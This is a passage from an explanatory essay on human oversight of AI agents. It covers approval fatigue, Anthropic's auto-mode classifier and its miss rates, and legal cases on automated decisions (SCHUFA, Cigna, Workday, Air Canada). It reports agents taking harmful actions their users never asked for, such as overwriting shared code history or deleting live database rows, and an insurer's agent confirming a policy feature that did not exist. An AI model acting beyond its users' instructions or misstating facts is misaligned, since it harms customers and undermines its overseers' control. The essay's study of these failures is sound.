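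The false payment is like a hidden defect because nothing on the clerk's dashboard signals a failure. An alert about the changed account number would probably help more than asking the clerk to watch more carefully, because it would make the problem visible. But too many alerts could become as tiring as a long series of prompts.

### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a model, rather than the user, review most actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can inspect them later. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, everything else goes to a classifier, a model that labels each action as one to allow or block.

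The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, flagging any action it is unsure about, then reasons more carefully about what it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

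In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the employee wanted. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not permit an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action, though it later argued that few people do this.

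On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had firmly set another default kept it, and enterprise customers at first had to opt in. In a 22 October update, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, also on the individual and team plans. For most actions, this moves users from approving (in the loop) to monitoring (on the loop), and those who never open the settings are moved without having chosen it.

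Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic supports the change with data from real sessions in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

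These sessions were real work, which avoids the main weakness of the paid experiment, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. A model graded the sessions, and its mistakes may resemble those of the model that approved the actions. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the auto mode figure will look better even if auto mode is no safer.

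Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also uses an automated reviewer. The company says the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

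How automated checks compare with human review also depends on what the reviewer needs to know. An automated check can recognise a command that deletes a database from the command itself, but it cannot tell from the agent's records whether the packaging supplier has really changed banks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the cases it can and sending people the uncertain ones, with the missing evidence clearly marked. Software would then handle the other 299 invoices, and the clerk would only be asked to phone the supplier.

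### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi believe that too many prompts are only part of the problem, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts to skim. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely.

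In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. If people catch errors because they are skilled in the work itself, a company should worry about them losing that skill. In an interview before the experiment, one person told the researchers, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study spent a long time changing something as small as a font size because an agent had written the code.

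There is less evidence of lasting damage to people's ability to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on research into older automation and chatbots. They cite an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding is only distantly related to a clerk's ability to spot a false invoice. The experiments with agents each lasted only a session or so, long enough to show fatigue but not a slow loss of skill. In the programming study, participants improved after seeing how their earlier solutions did, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second.

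That improvement gives some support to the objection, considered by Mitchell and colleagues, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and answer that tired people do not read explanations and that a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust.

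Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both developers and deployers. Developers could have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, group related actions so people can review them together, and save approval for decisions that need a person. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also drop targets that reward speed, and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit if it goes ahead. The researchers have not tested these measures together, and they admit that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

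Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that approval prompts often fail, but it takes most of the decisions away from the user, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want to help users decide better. The 13.6% figure doesn't show which approach is better, because it measures how people respond to one kind of prompt, which Anthropic designed. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better prompts more than halved unsafe approvals, but reviewers with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Better design can therefore improve human approval considerably, but there is little sign yet that it can make approval reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

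A company can test how well its own staff catch errors by planting known ones, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a manager could misuse the results, so the company should tell staff about them in advance. For example, the accounts department could send itself a false change of bank details every few weeks, using an account the company owns. If the clerk pays without phoning to confirm the change, the company gets its $8,400 back and learns that its approval step is not working.

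## When a suggestion works as a decision

When a clerk approves every payment without checking it, the result for the company is the same as if the software had made the payments itself. Courts and regulators have already dealt with this problem in lending, health insurance and hiring. None of the software was an AI agent, and in each case its makers or users could point to someone else who formally made the final decision.

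### A credit score that settled the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It scores people by assigning each one to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

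SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's defence mattered because the article would not apply to its scores if the company only gave advice. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed, and the German court asked the EU's highest court whether a score could itself be a decision.

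In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it met the article's three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the court found the word broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court, banks refuse loans "in almost all cases" to consumers whose scores are too low.

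The CJEU also considered what would happen if it treated the score as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal as the decision. OQ would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would owe her an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Because the score counts as a decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract that people can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must let an authority or court weigh that claim.

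Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what SCHUFA's customers do with it. The CJEU relied on the German court's account of how banks behave, and MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and evidence at another, and SCHUFA cannot tell which by examining its own software.

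### 1.2 seconds per denial

The bank at least received a score and could have looked for other evidence. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed decisions about patients without opening their files, according to a 2023 investigation by The Capitol Forum and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

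Cigna's PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If not, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor, who signs off on denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

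Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that manual review would be inefficient and would require hiring many more doctors.

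One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays, not whether a patient receives care. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

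Muney's defence helps show where the decision was made. In 2014, Cigna officials estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that the company had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Whoever approved that change decided thousands of claims in advance, and the doctors' later signatures apparently changed little. It may be fine for an insurer to set such a rule, but a rule is different from a doctor's judgement of an individual case. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

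The reports led to scrutiny from state and federal regulators and a congressional committee. Two Cigna members also sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, they allege that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

### Software that screens job applicants

In the third dispute, applicants are suing Workday, which sells employers a platform for collecting and screening job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time. One of the jobs allegedly matched work he was already doing as a contractor for the company that was hiring. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

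American law forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, and its definition of "employer" includes an employer's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the central claims to proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview.

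Judge Rita Lin distinguished Workday's tools from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin saw no reason to treat a function differently because an employer had delegated it to software rather than a person.

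Lin also gave a reason much like the CJEU's concern about a gap in protection. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

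Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true. She did not find that Workday's software had rejected him or discriminated against anyone, and she dismissed some of his claims, including the one that treated Workday as an employment agency. Her argument suggests how a recommendation in favour of one person can decide the outcome for another, though it doesn't show that every recommendation is a decision. If 400 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest, the recruiter can choose among those 20, but the ranking has already ruled out the other 380.

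In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed applicants over 40 to bring their age claims together, because Mobley had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (MLex, 2025) reports that Lin considered the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants common to the group, however much weight particular employers give its output. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, that weight was crucial. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let further claims proceed under California law and a federal disability law.

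More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses whether to turn on the disputed features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

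Workday adds in its filing that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject or ignore them, and they would report those outcomes whether or not the software had any influence. A better comparison would look at outcomes with the features on and off for everyone who applied for similar jobs, including those who got interviews.

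### The EU's exemption for preparatory systems

Lawmakers have also tried to distinguish systems that influence decisions from those that only help prepare them, before the systems go on sale. The EU AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including screening job applications and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

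To qualify, a system must do at least one of four kinds of work. It can perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It can improve something a person has finished, for instance by polishing a draft's language. It can look for decisions that depart from earlier patterns, such as a teacher's unusual grades, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review. Or it can prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents that someone will read.

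The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, economic situation or behaviour. SCHUFA's score is profiling, so a similar system would have to meet the requirements even if every bank ignored its scores. So would software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. A program that translates their CVs would probably be exempt, although a bad translation could still keep someone from getting an interview.

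The provider, usually the developer, makes this assessment itself and must document it before selling the system. It has to judge the system by its intended purpose, but the system's actual influence depends partly on how the customer uses it. A tool that summarises job applications neutrally may be preparatory if recruiters also read the originals. If they stop reading the originals, anything the summary omits can no longer help the applicant, even though the software has not changed.

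The high-risk requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The SCHUFA ruling rests on the GDPR, so the postponement does not affect it.

### A coding agent that only proposes

A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, even though the scoring system takes no action in the outside world. Conversely, an agent can take many steps and still leave the decision to a person. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a payment program. The agent works unsupervised for three hours in a separate copy of the code. It reads dozens of files, tries two approaches that fail, writes a third, runs the tests and returns a proposed change. The program that customers use does not change until the developer accepts the proposal.

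This agent has far more discretion than SCHUFA's formula. Its process is agentic, because the agent chose and carried out many steps that nobody approved. But it gives the payment program only a suggestion, so its effect on that program is assistive.

An agent that only proposes code changes can still have effects before anyone reviews its proposal. It may affect other systems while it works, for example by running its tests against a live database or sending confidential code to an outside service. Some teams also set their software to accept a proposed change automatically once the tests pass, so the change takes effect with no further decision by a person.

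The size of a suggestion matters too. A developer has time to check a 30-line change carefully, but reading 2,000 lines at 400 lines an hour takes five hours, longer than the agent spent writing them. A developer who accepts the change after checking only the summary and that the tests passed somewhat resembles the Cigna doctor, even though every line was available to read.

### When the decision stays with the person

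These cases suggest that a recommendation is real when the person receiving it can see its basis, has the time and knowledge to judge it, can refuse it without penalty, and sometimes does refuse it.

A person who cannot see the basis for a recommendation can only accept it or ignore it. A loan officer who receives only a score cannot tell that it reflects a debt the applicant has already repaid. Reviewers need access to the evidence itself, because an explanation written by the same system may repeat its mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a related condition to software that advises doctors.

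A person needs both time and knowledge to judge a suggestion. Cigna's doctors had medical training but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A new clerk might have all afternoon to study the $8,400 invoice but not know that thieves often send false changes of bank details. The experiments on automation bias show that even people with both time and knowledge can miss errors.

Penalties for refusing are often informal. If accepting takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation and a meeting, staff will learn to accept. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica does not report that the company punished slow doctors, but doctors scored on speed get no credit for opening a file. Fear of blame can also discourage refusal. A clerk who delays a genuine payment may have to answer to an angry supplier, while one who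 pays a false invoice can say that the software had marked it as matched.

The table applies the test to four people, using the German court's account of lenders and ProPublica's account of Cigna.

| Who receives the recommendation | Sees its basis? | Has time and knowledge? | Can refuse without penalty? | Sometimes refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with a low SCHUFA score | No, the weights are secret | Not enough knowledge to judge the score | Formally free to lend | Almost never |
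| Cigna doctor with a batch of denials | No, the file stays closed | Almost no time | Unclear, but Cigna tracks speed | Unclear |
| Developer with a 30-line change | Yes, every line | Usually | Usually | Depends on the team |
| Developer with 2,000 lines and a deadline | Yes, in principle | Not before the deadline | Only by missing the deadline | Depends on the team |

The answers can differ within one job. The recruiter with 400 applications might pass the test for the 20 at the top of the list and fail it for everyone else. Passing is also a matter of degree, so the test will not always give a court or a manager a clear answer. It is most useful for finding what to change, such as the closed file, the deadline or the scorecard.

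### Does a low refusal rate just mean good advice?

One objection to the last part of the test is that a careful person will almost never refuse a system's advice if it is excellent, so a company that insists on refusals will make its results worse. A lender could reasonably say that it acts on low scores because people who have them often fail to repay.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the person refuses, and *f* the share of right ones that the person refuses by mistake. The refusal rate *r* is then:

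*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A low refusal rate can mean that the advice is good or that the review is poor. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 1% of recommendations and never refuse a right one. The first catches every error made by a system that is wrong 1% of the time. The second catches only one in 20 errors made by a system that is wrong 20% of the time, and so accepts 19 wrong recommendations in every 100.

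A high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are making the decisions either. If a manager required them to refuse 5% of recommendations, they could meet the target by refusing at random. Refusals are best treated as evidence about the other three conditions, which are whether a reviewer can see the basis for a recommendation, judge it and refuse freely. A reviewer who can do all three still holds the decision, even if they have refused nothing because no bad recommendation has yet arrived.

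Telling the two reviewers apart requires information from outside the review. This can come from planting errors or from having someone with enough time judge a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the recommendation. Such a check should find about 19 errors in 100 cases accepted by the second reviewer and none in those accepted by the first.

Appeals can also help show whether the original decisions were right, though they are a biased sample. In a later report, ProPublica described a letter from the chair of the congressional committee examining PXDX. She noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five denials of requests for procedures, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned, so appeals reversed around 16% of all such denials. This casts doubt on the idea that the original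 decisions were almost always right, although some appeals may have succeeded because of new documents.

Those denials did not go through PXDX. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Even if all of them won, their appeals would not show whether the other 95% were wrongly denied, since those people may have had weak claims or may have paid a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

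The quality of the advice also doesn't affect who made the decision. The CJEU never asked whether OQ's score was accurate, and the right in Article 22 applies whether or not a score is accurate. A bank that relies only on an excellent score may make good loans, but the score still determines who gets them. The bank might sensibly prefer that arrangement, but it would then need to meet the rules for automated decisions instead of describing the score as advice.

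The bank's defence has a further weakness, because the bank can usually check the score only for people it lends to. It learns that a high score was wrong when the borrower fails to repay, but it normally never finds out that someone it refused for a low score would have repaid. To learn how often its refusals are mistaken, the bank would have to lend to some applicants with low scores and see who repays. Employers have the same problem with applicants they don't interview.

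## Whether handing a task to an agent transfers authority

A bank still has to turn an applicant down itself, however closely it follows its credit scores. An agent could read the score, send the refusal and close the file without waiting for anyone. Many writers conclude that a company that adopts an agent has handed over authority as well as improved its software.

The trade press often claims that handing a task to an agent transfers authority. *Agentic AI what changes when AI decides*, from the training company New Horizons, calls the gap between assistive and agentic AI "a matter of authority". Insurance Thought Leadership's *Agentic AI Is a Structural Shift* describes a move from advisory systems to delegated ones, not "a simple upgrade". Researchers use similar terms. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system", and *Agentic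 AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, describes a "progressive transfer of decision authority" from people to agents.

### The argument step by step

1. Authority over an action is the power to bring it about without a further decision by someone else.
2. An assistive system leaves that power with its user, because its output has no effect until the user acts.
3. An agent with a goal and working credentials has that power over every choice its instructions leave open.
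4. An upgrade changes how well a system does a task, not who decides.
5. Replacing an assistive system with an agent therefore reallocates authority, whether or not it also improves the work.

The agent that pays without asking can send the $8,400 while the clerk is at lunch, which the copilot cannot do even if it runs on the same model.

Much of the argument depends on defining authority as the power to act, whereas people often use the word for a right to decide, such as a judge's. A burglar who has learned the combination of a safe has authority only in the first sense, because he can open the safe but has no right to. The definition fits agents because their credentials work whether or not anyone ought to be using them. But it also means that an agent can have authority that nobody would defend giving it.

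It is safer to say that an assistive system leaves its user the power to act than to say that the user still exercises judgement. Cigna's doctors kept the power to refuse, but they signed so quickly that they exercised little judgement of their own. A company can therefore lose control of its decisions even when it uses only an assistive system.

The authority an agent gains also varies by action. An agent that must ask before paying a supplier has no authority over the payment, but it may still have authority over the supplier's record. Users seem to recognise such differences. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from agents, participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

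The claim that an upgrade doesn't increase an agent's authority needs the most revision, because a better model can do more with the permissions it already has. Feng and colleagues support the claim by treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. But suppose the company gave last year's agent a browser tool, and the agent kept getting lost in the accounting program's menus. Its successor, with the same permissions, finds the page for editing supplier records at the first attempt. If authority is a power, the upgrade has increased the agent's authority.

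### Can an instrument hold authority?

One objection is that software is an instrument, and an instrument has no more authority than the pen used to sign a contract. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, takes this view and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

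This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that an action can happen without a person's further decision. An instrument can make that possible, as a mousetrap does when it kills a mouse while the householder is asleep. If "authority" seems the wrong word for a mousetrap or an agent, the same change can be described in terms of the clerk. Every payment used to need the clerk's decision, and now some do not.

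Still, the objection raises the useful question of who gained the power the clerk no longer has to exercise. Part of it went to the administrator who wrote the agent's instructions, which now determine what happens to invoices the administrator will never see. Part went to the model's developer. An update that makes the model less likely to flag new bank accounts changes the outcome for every customer whose instructions don't cover such accounts. *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's account of an article on people and AI acting together, similarly argues that human decisions, institutional goals and technical design enable and limit an agent's apparent initiative.

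It is therefore more accurate to say that the company has reallocated authority than that it has transferred it to an AI. Some of that authority went to other people, who may not know they have it.

### Machines that acted before agents

Banks have carried out scheduled payments for decades, and programs traded shares long before language models were connected to tools. If handing tasks to those systems did not transfer authority, handing them to an agent may not either. That depends on which decisions each arrangement leaves open.

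| Arrangement | What a person settles in advance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order for rent | The payee, the amount and the date | Nothing |
| Direct debit for electricity | The payee | The amount, which the electricity company sets |
| Trading program | What it may trade, by which rules and within which limits | When to trade, how much and at what price |
| Agent that processes invoices | The goal, the tools and any limits | Which invoices to trust, which account to pay, which records to change and what to tell the supplier |

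A tenant who sets up a standing order makes the whole decision, and the bank only carries it out. A direct debit hands over some authority, but to the electricity company rather than the bank. A trading program makes its own choices within its rules, and it can keep making them when nobody wants it to, as happened at Knight Capital.

The objection shows that people transferred authority to software before agents existed, and that doing so does not require AI. This refutes the claim that agents are the first software with authority, but it doesn't show that agents have none.

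Agents differ in how much they are left to decide, and in whether anyone has thought about those decisions beforehand. Whoever programs a trading system writes its decision rules, even if they misjudge the effects. Someone who tells an agent to "process incoming invoices" has probably not considered what it should do when a supplier changes banks. According to *Babysitting AI Agents*, users delegate "considerable authority over how the task is carried out" as well as the task itself, which gives agents more opportunity to act in ways users don't expect.

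### Does an override keep the authority with the person?

The clerk at the dashboard can stop a payment, and the company can switch the agent off, so it may seem that neither has given up any authority.

People often hold authority that someone else can withdraw. A company can dismiss its purchasing manager, but until it does, she can place orders in its name. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that use people's online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation and argues that without it, delegation begins to resemble handing over the account. Being able to take authority back is therefore a normal feature of delegation and doesn't show that no authority was delegated.

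The objection is right that "transfer" is misleading in one respect. The company no longer has the $8,400 after transferring it, but when it lets an agent pay invoices, it shares its authority, usually on terms that let it end the arrangement. The clerk can usually still pay invoices too. The company does lose the assurance that no payment will go out unless a person decides to make it.

### A gradual change

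*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* treats decision authority as a continuum, with people and agents able to share that authority in different ways. For example, a company might let an AI system pay invoices of up to $100 in January, $1,000 in March and $10,000 in June, and no single date would mark the system's change from assistant to agent.

Each step still moves authority over particular payments. An invoice for $8,400 waits for the clerk in May but not in June. Because the change is gradual, there is good reason not to say that a whole system crosses a line at one moment, but the argument still holds for each action. The change may also be easier to miss because the company never has to approve all of it at once.

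### Authority that moves without a decision

Sometimes the people affected do not approve any step. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who never opened their settings lost most of their approval prompts. Anthropic, rather than those users, decided to change who approved their agent's actions, and the change did not depend on a better model.

A connected service could have the same effect. Suppose the company approves a connection to its accounting package when the connection offers only tools for reading, and the vendor later adds a tool for editing supplier records. If the company's settings accept new tools automatically, the agent gains write access.

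Architecture & Governance's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* describes a related failure at companies that give an agent working access without deciding what the agent may do with that access. According to the article, pilot projects don't expose the gap because they cover narrow tasks under close supervision. In one example, an insurer's agent confirmed in writing that a customer's annuity included a "5% downside rider", an optional feature that the policy did not have. The agent had assumed a standard feature applied without checking the policy.

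A single update can therefore make a model more accurate and also remove an approval step. The argument's distinction between an upgrade and a change in who decides still holds, but a buyer cannot tell from the word "update" which one they have received.

### Accountability does not move with authority

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. An agent can pay the wrong account, but it has no money of its own to repay the loss, and nobody can sue it. People and organisations remain accountable even when they did not choose the action.

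Some definitions of delegation blur the difference between assigning a task and transferring authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition. That makes sense between people, since an employee who accepts a task can also accept the blame for doing it badly. A company that applied the definition to its software might wrongly believe that by handing over its invoices it had also handed over the blame for mistakes.

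Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates to an agent must answer for its actions, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability", which involves giving reasons to the people affected. On this view, the researcher whose agent turned away her students owes them an explanation, even if her instructions seemed sensible when she wrote them. This is a moral claim, and the law often requires more before making anyone pay.

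### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law uses "agent" in the older sense of a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take an action. She has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that she may act for the principal.

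Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager never to spend more than $5,000 without permission, and she orders $8,400 of packaging. The supplier knows her job title, has filled her orders for years and has never heard of the limit. She had no actual authority to place this order, but she probably had apparent authority, so the company would have to honour it. The company could try to recover its loss from her, because she broke its instructions.

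Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. This problem doesn't arise in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the alleged agent is a company and not its program. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on what the outsider believes. If a company gives an AI agent the address "purchasing@" and lets it place orders every week, suppliers will expect the company to honor those orders. Courts may extend the doctrine to such cases, or they may reach the same result by treating the agent's messages as the company's own.

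American contract law had rules for programs that make agreements well before language models existed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did. If a company's agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000, the company cannot escape the contract just because nobody reviewed the order, although the general law on mistakes may still help it.

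The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts that electronic agents help to form, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. That condition does not settle the hardest cases, such as an order that an agent placed because of hostile text in an email. The model law's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it. They also acknowledge that AI might produce programs able to act autonomously, and leave courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

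### Where the comparison with human agents fails

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines how far these ideas extend to AI. Agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents both deal with problems that also arise with AI agents. An agent often knows more than its principal about what it is doing, has discretion over how to do it, and may not act loyally. Kolt finds both frameworks useful for describing the risks but doubts that their usual remedies will work on AI agents.

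Employers manage staff through incentives, monitoring, and penalties for breaking rules. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. A clerk has a reason to phone the supplier about the new account because she might lose her job, but the invoice agent has no salary or career to protect. It may also process the next hundred invoices before anyone works out why it accepted the first. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and support rules on liability.

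Baum and colleagues identify another difference from the economic theory, which assumes that an agent has its own interests and that a principal can align them through incentives. An AI agent may instead have acquired dispositions that differ from its user's wishes, or its behaviour may drift over time. Talking to the agent is also a less dependable remedy. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why a rule matters and correct her if she doesn't. An AI agent may answer the same question very well, but the conversation may not change what it does next.

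The comparison with an employee also fails when something goes wrong. A company can try to recover the cost of an unauthorised order from the purchasing manager who placed it. If software placed the order, the company has to seek the money from the vendor, whose contract may limit its liability.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A small claim in Canada shows how a company can remain accountable even when its software had no authority to act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a refund for a bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling after a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While Moffatt was looking for flights, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the discount after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this.

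Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), on Barry Sookman's site, reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

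The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. The tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of the website against another, and it ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02.

By this definition, the chatbot was an assistive system. It supplied information, Moffatt decided to book, and employees decided about the refund. Air Canada had to pay anyway, so a company cannot limit its accountability just by restricting its software to suggestions. The decision is a weaker guide to how far that accountability extends, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. It was also based on Air Canada's lack of care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The outcome did not depend on whether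 the chatbot had apparent authority to change the fare rules.

### A shopper's permission on Amazon's site

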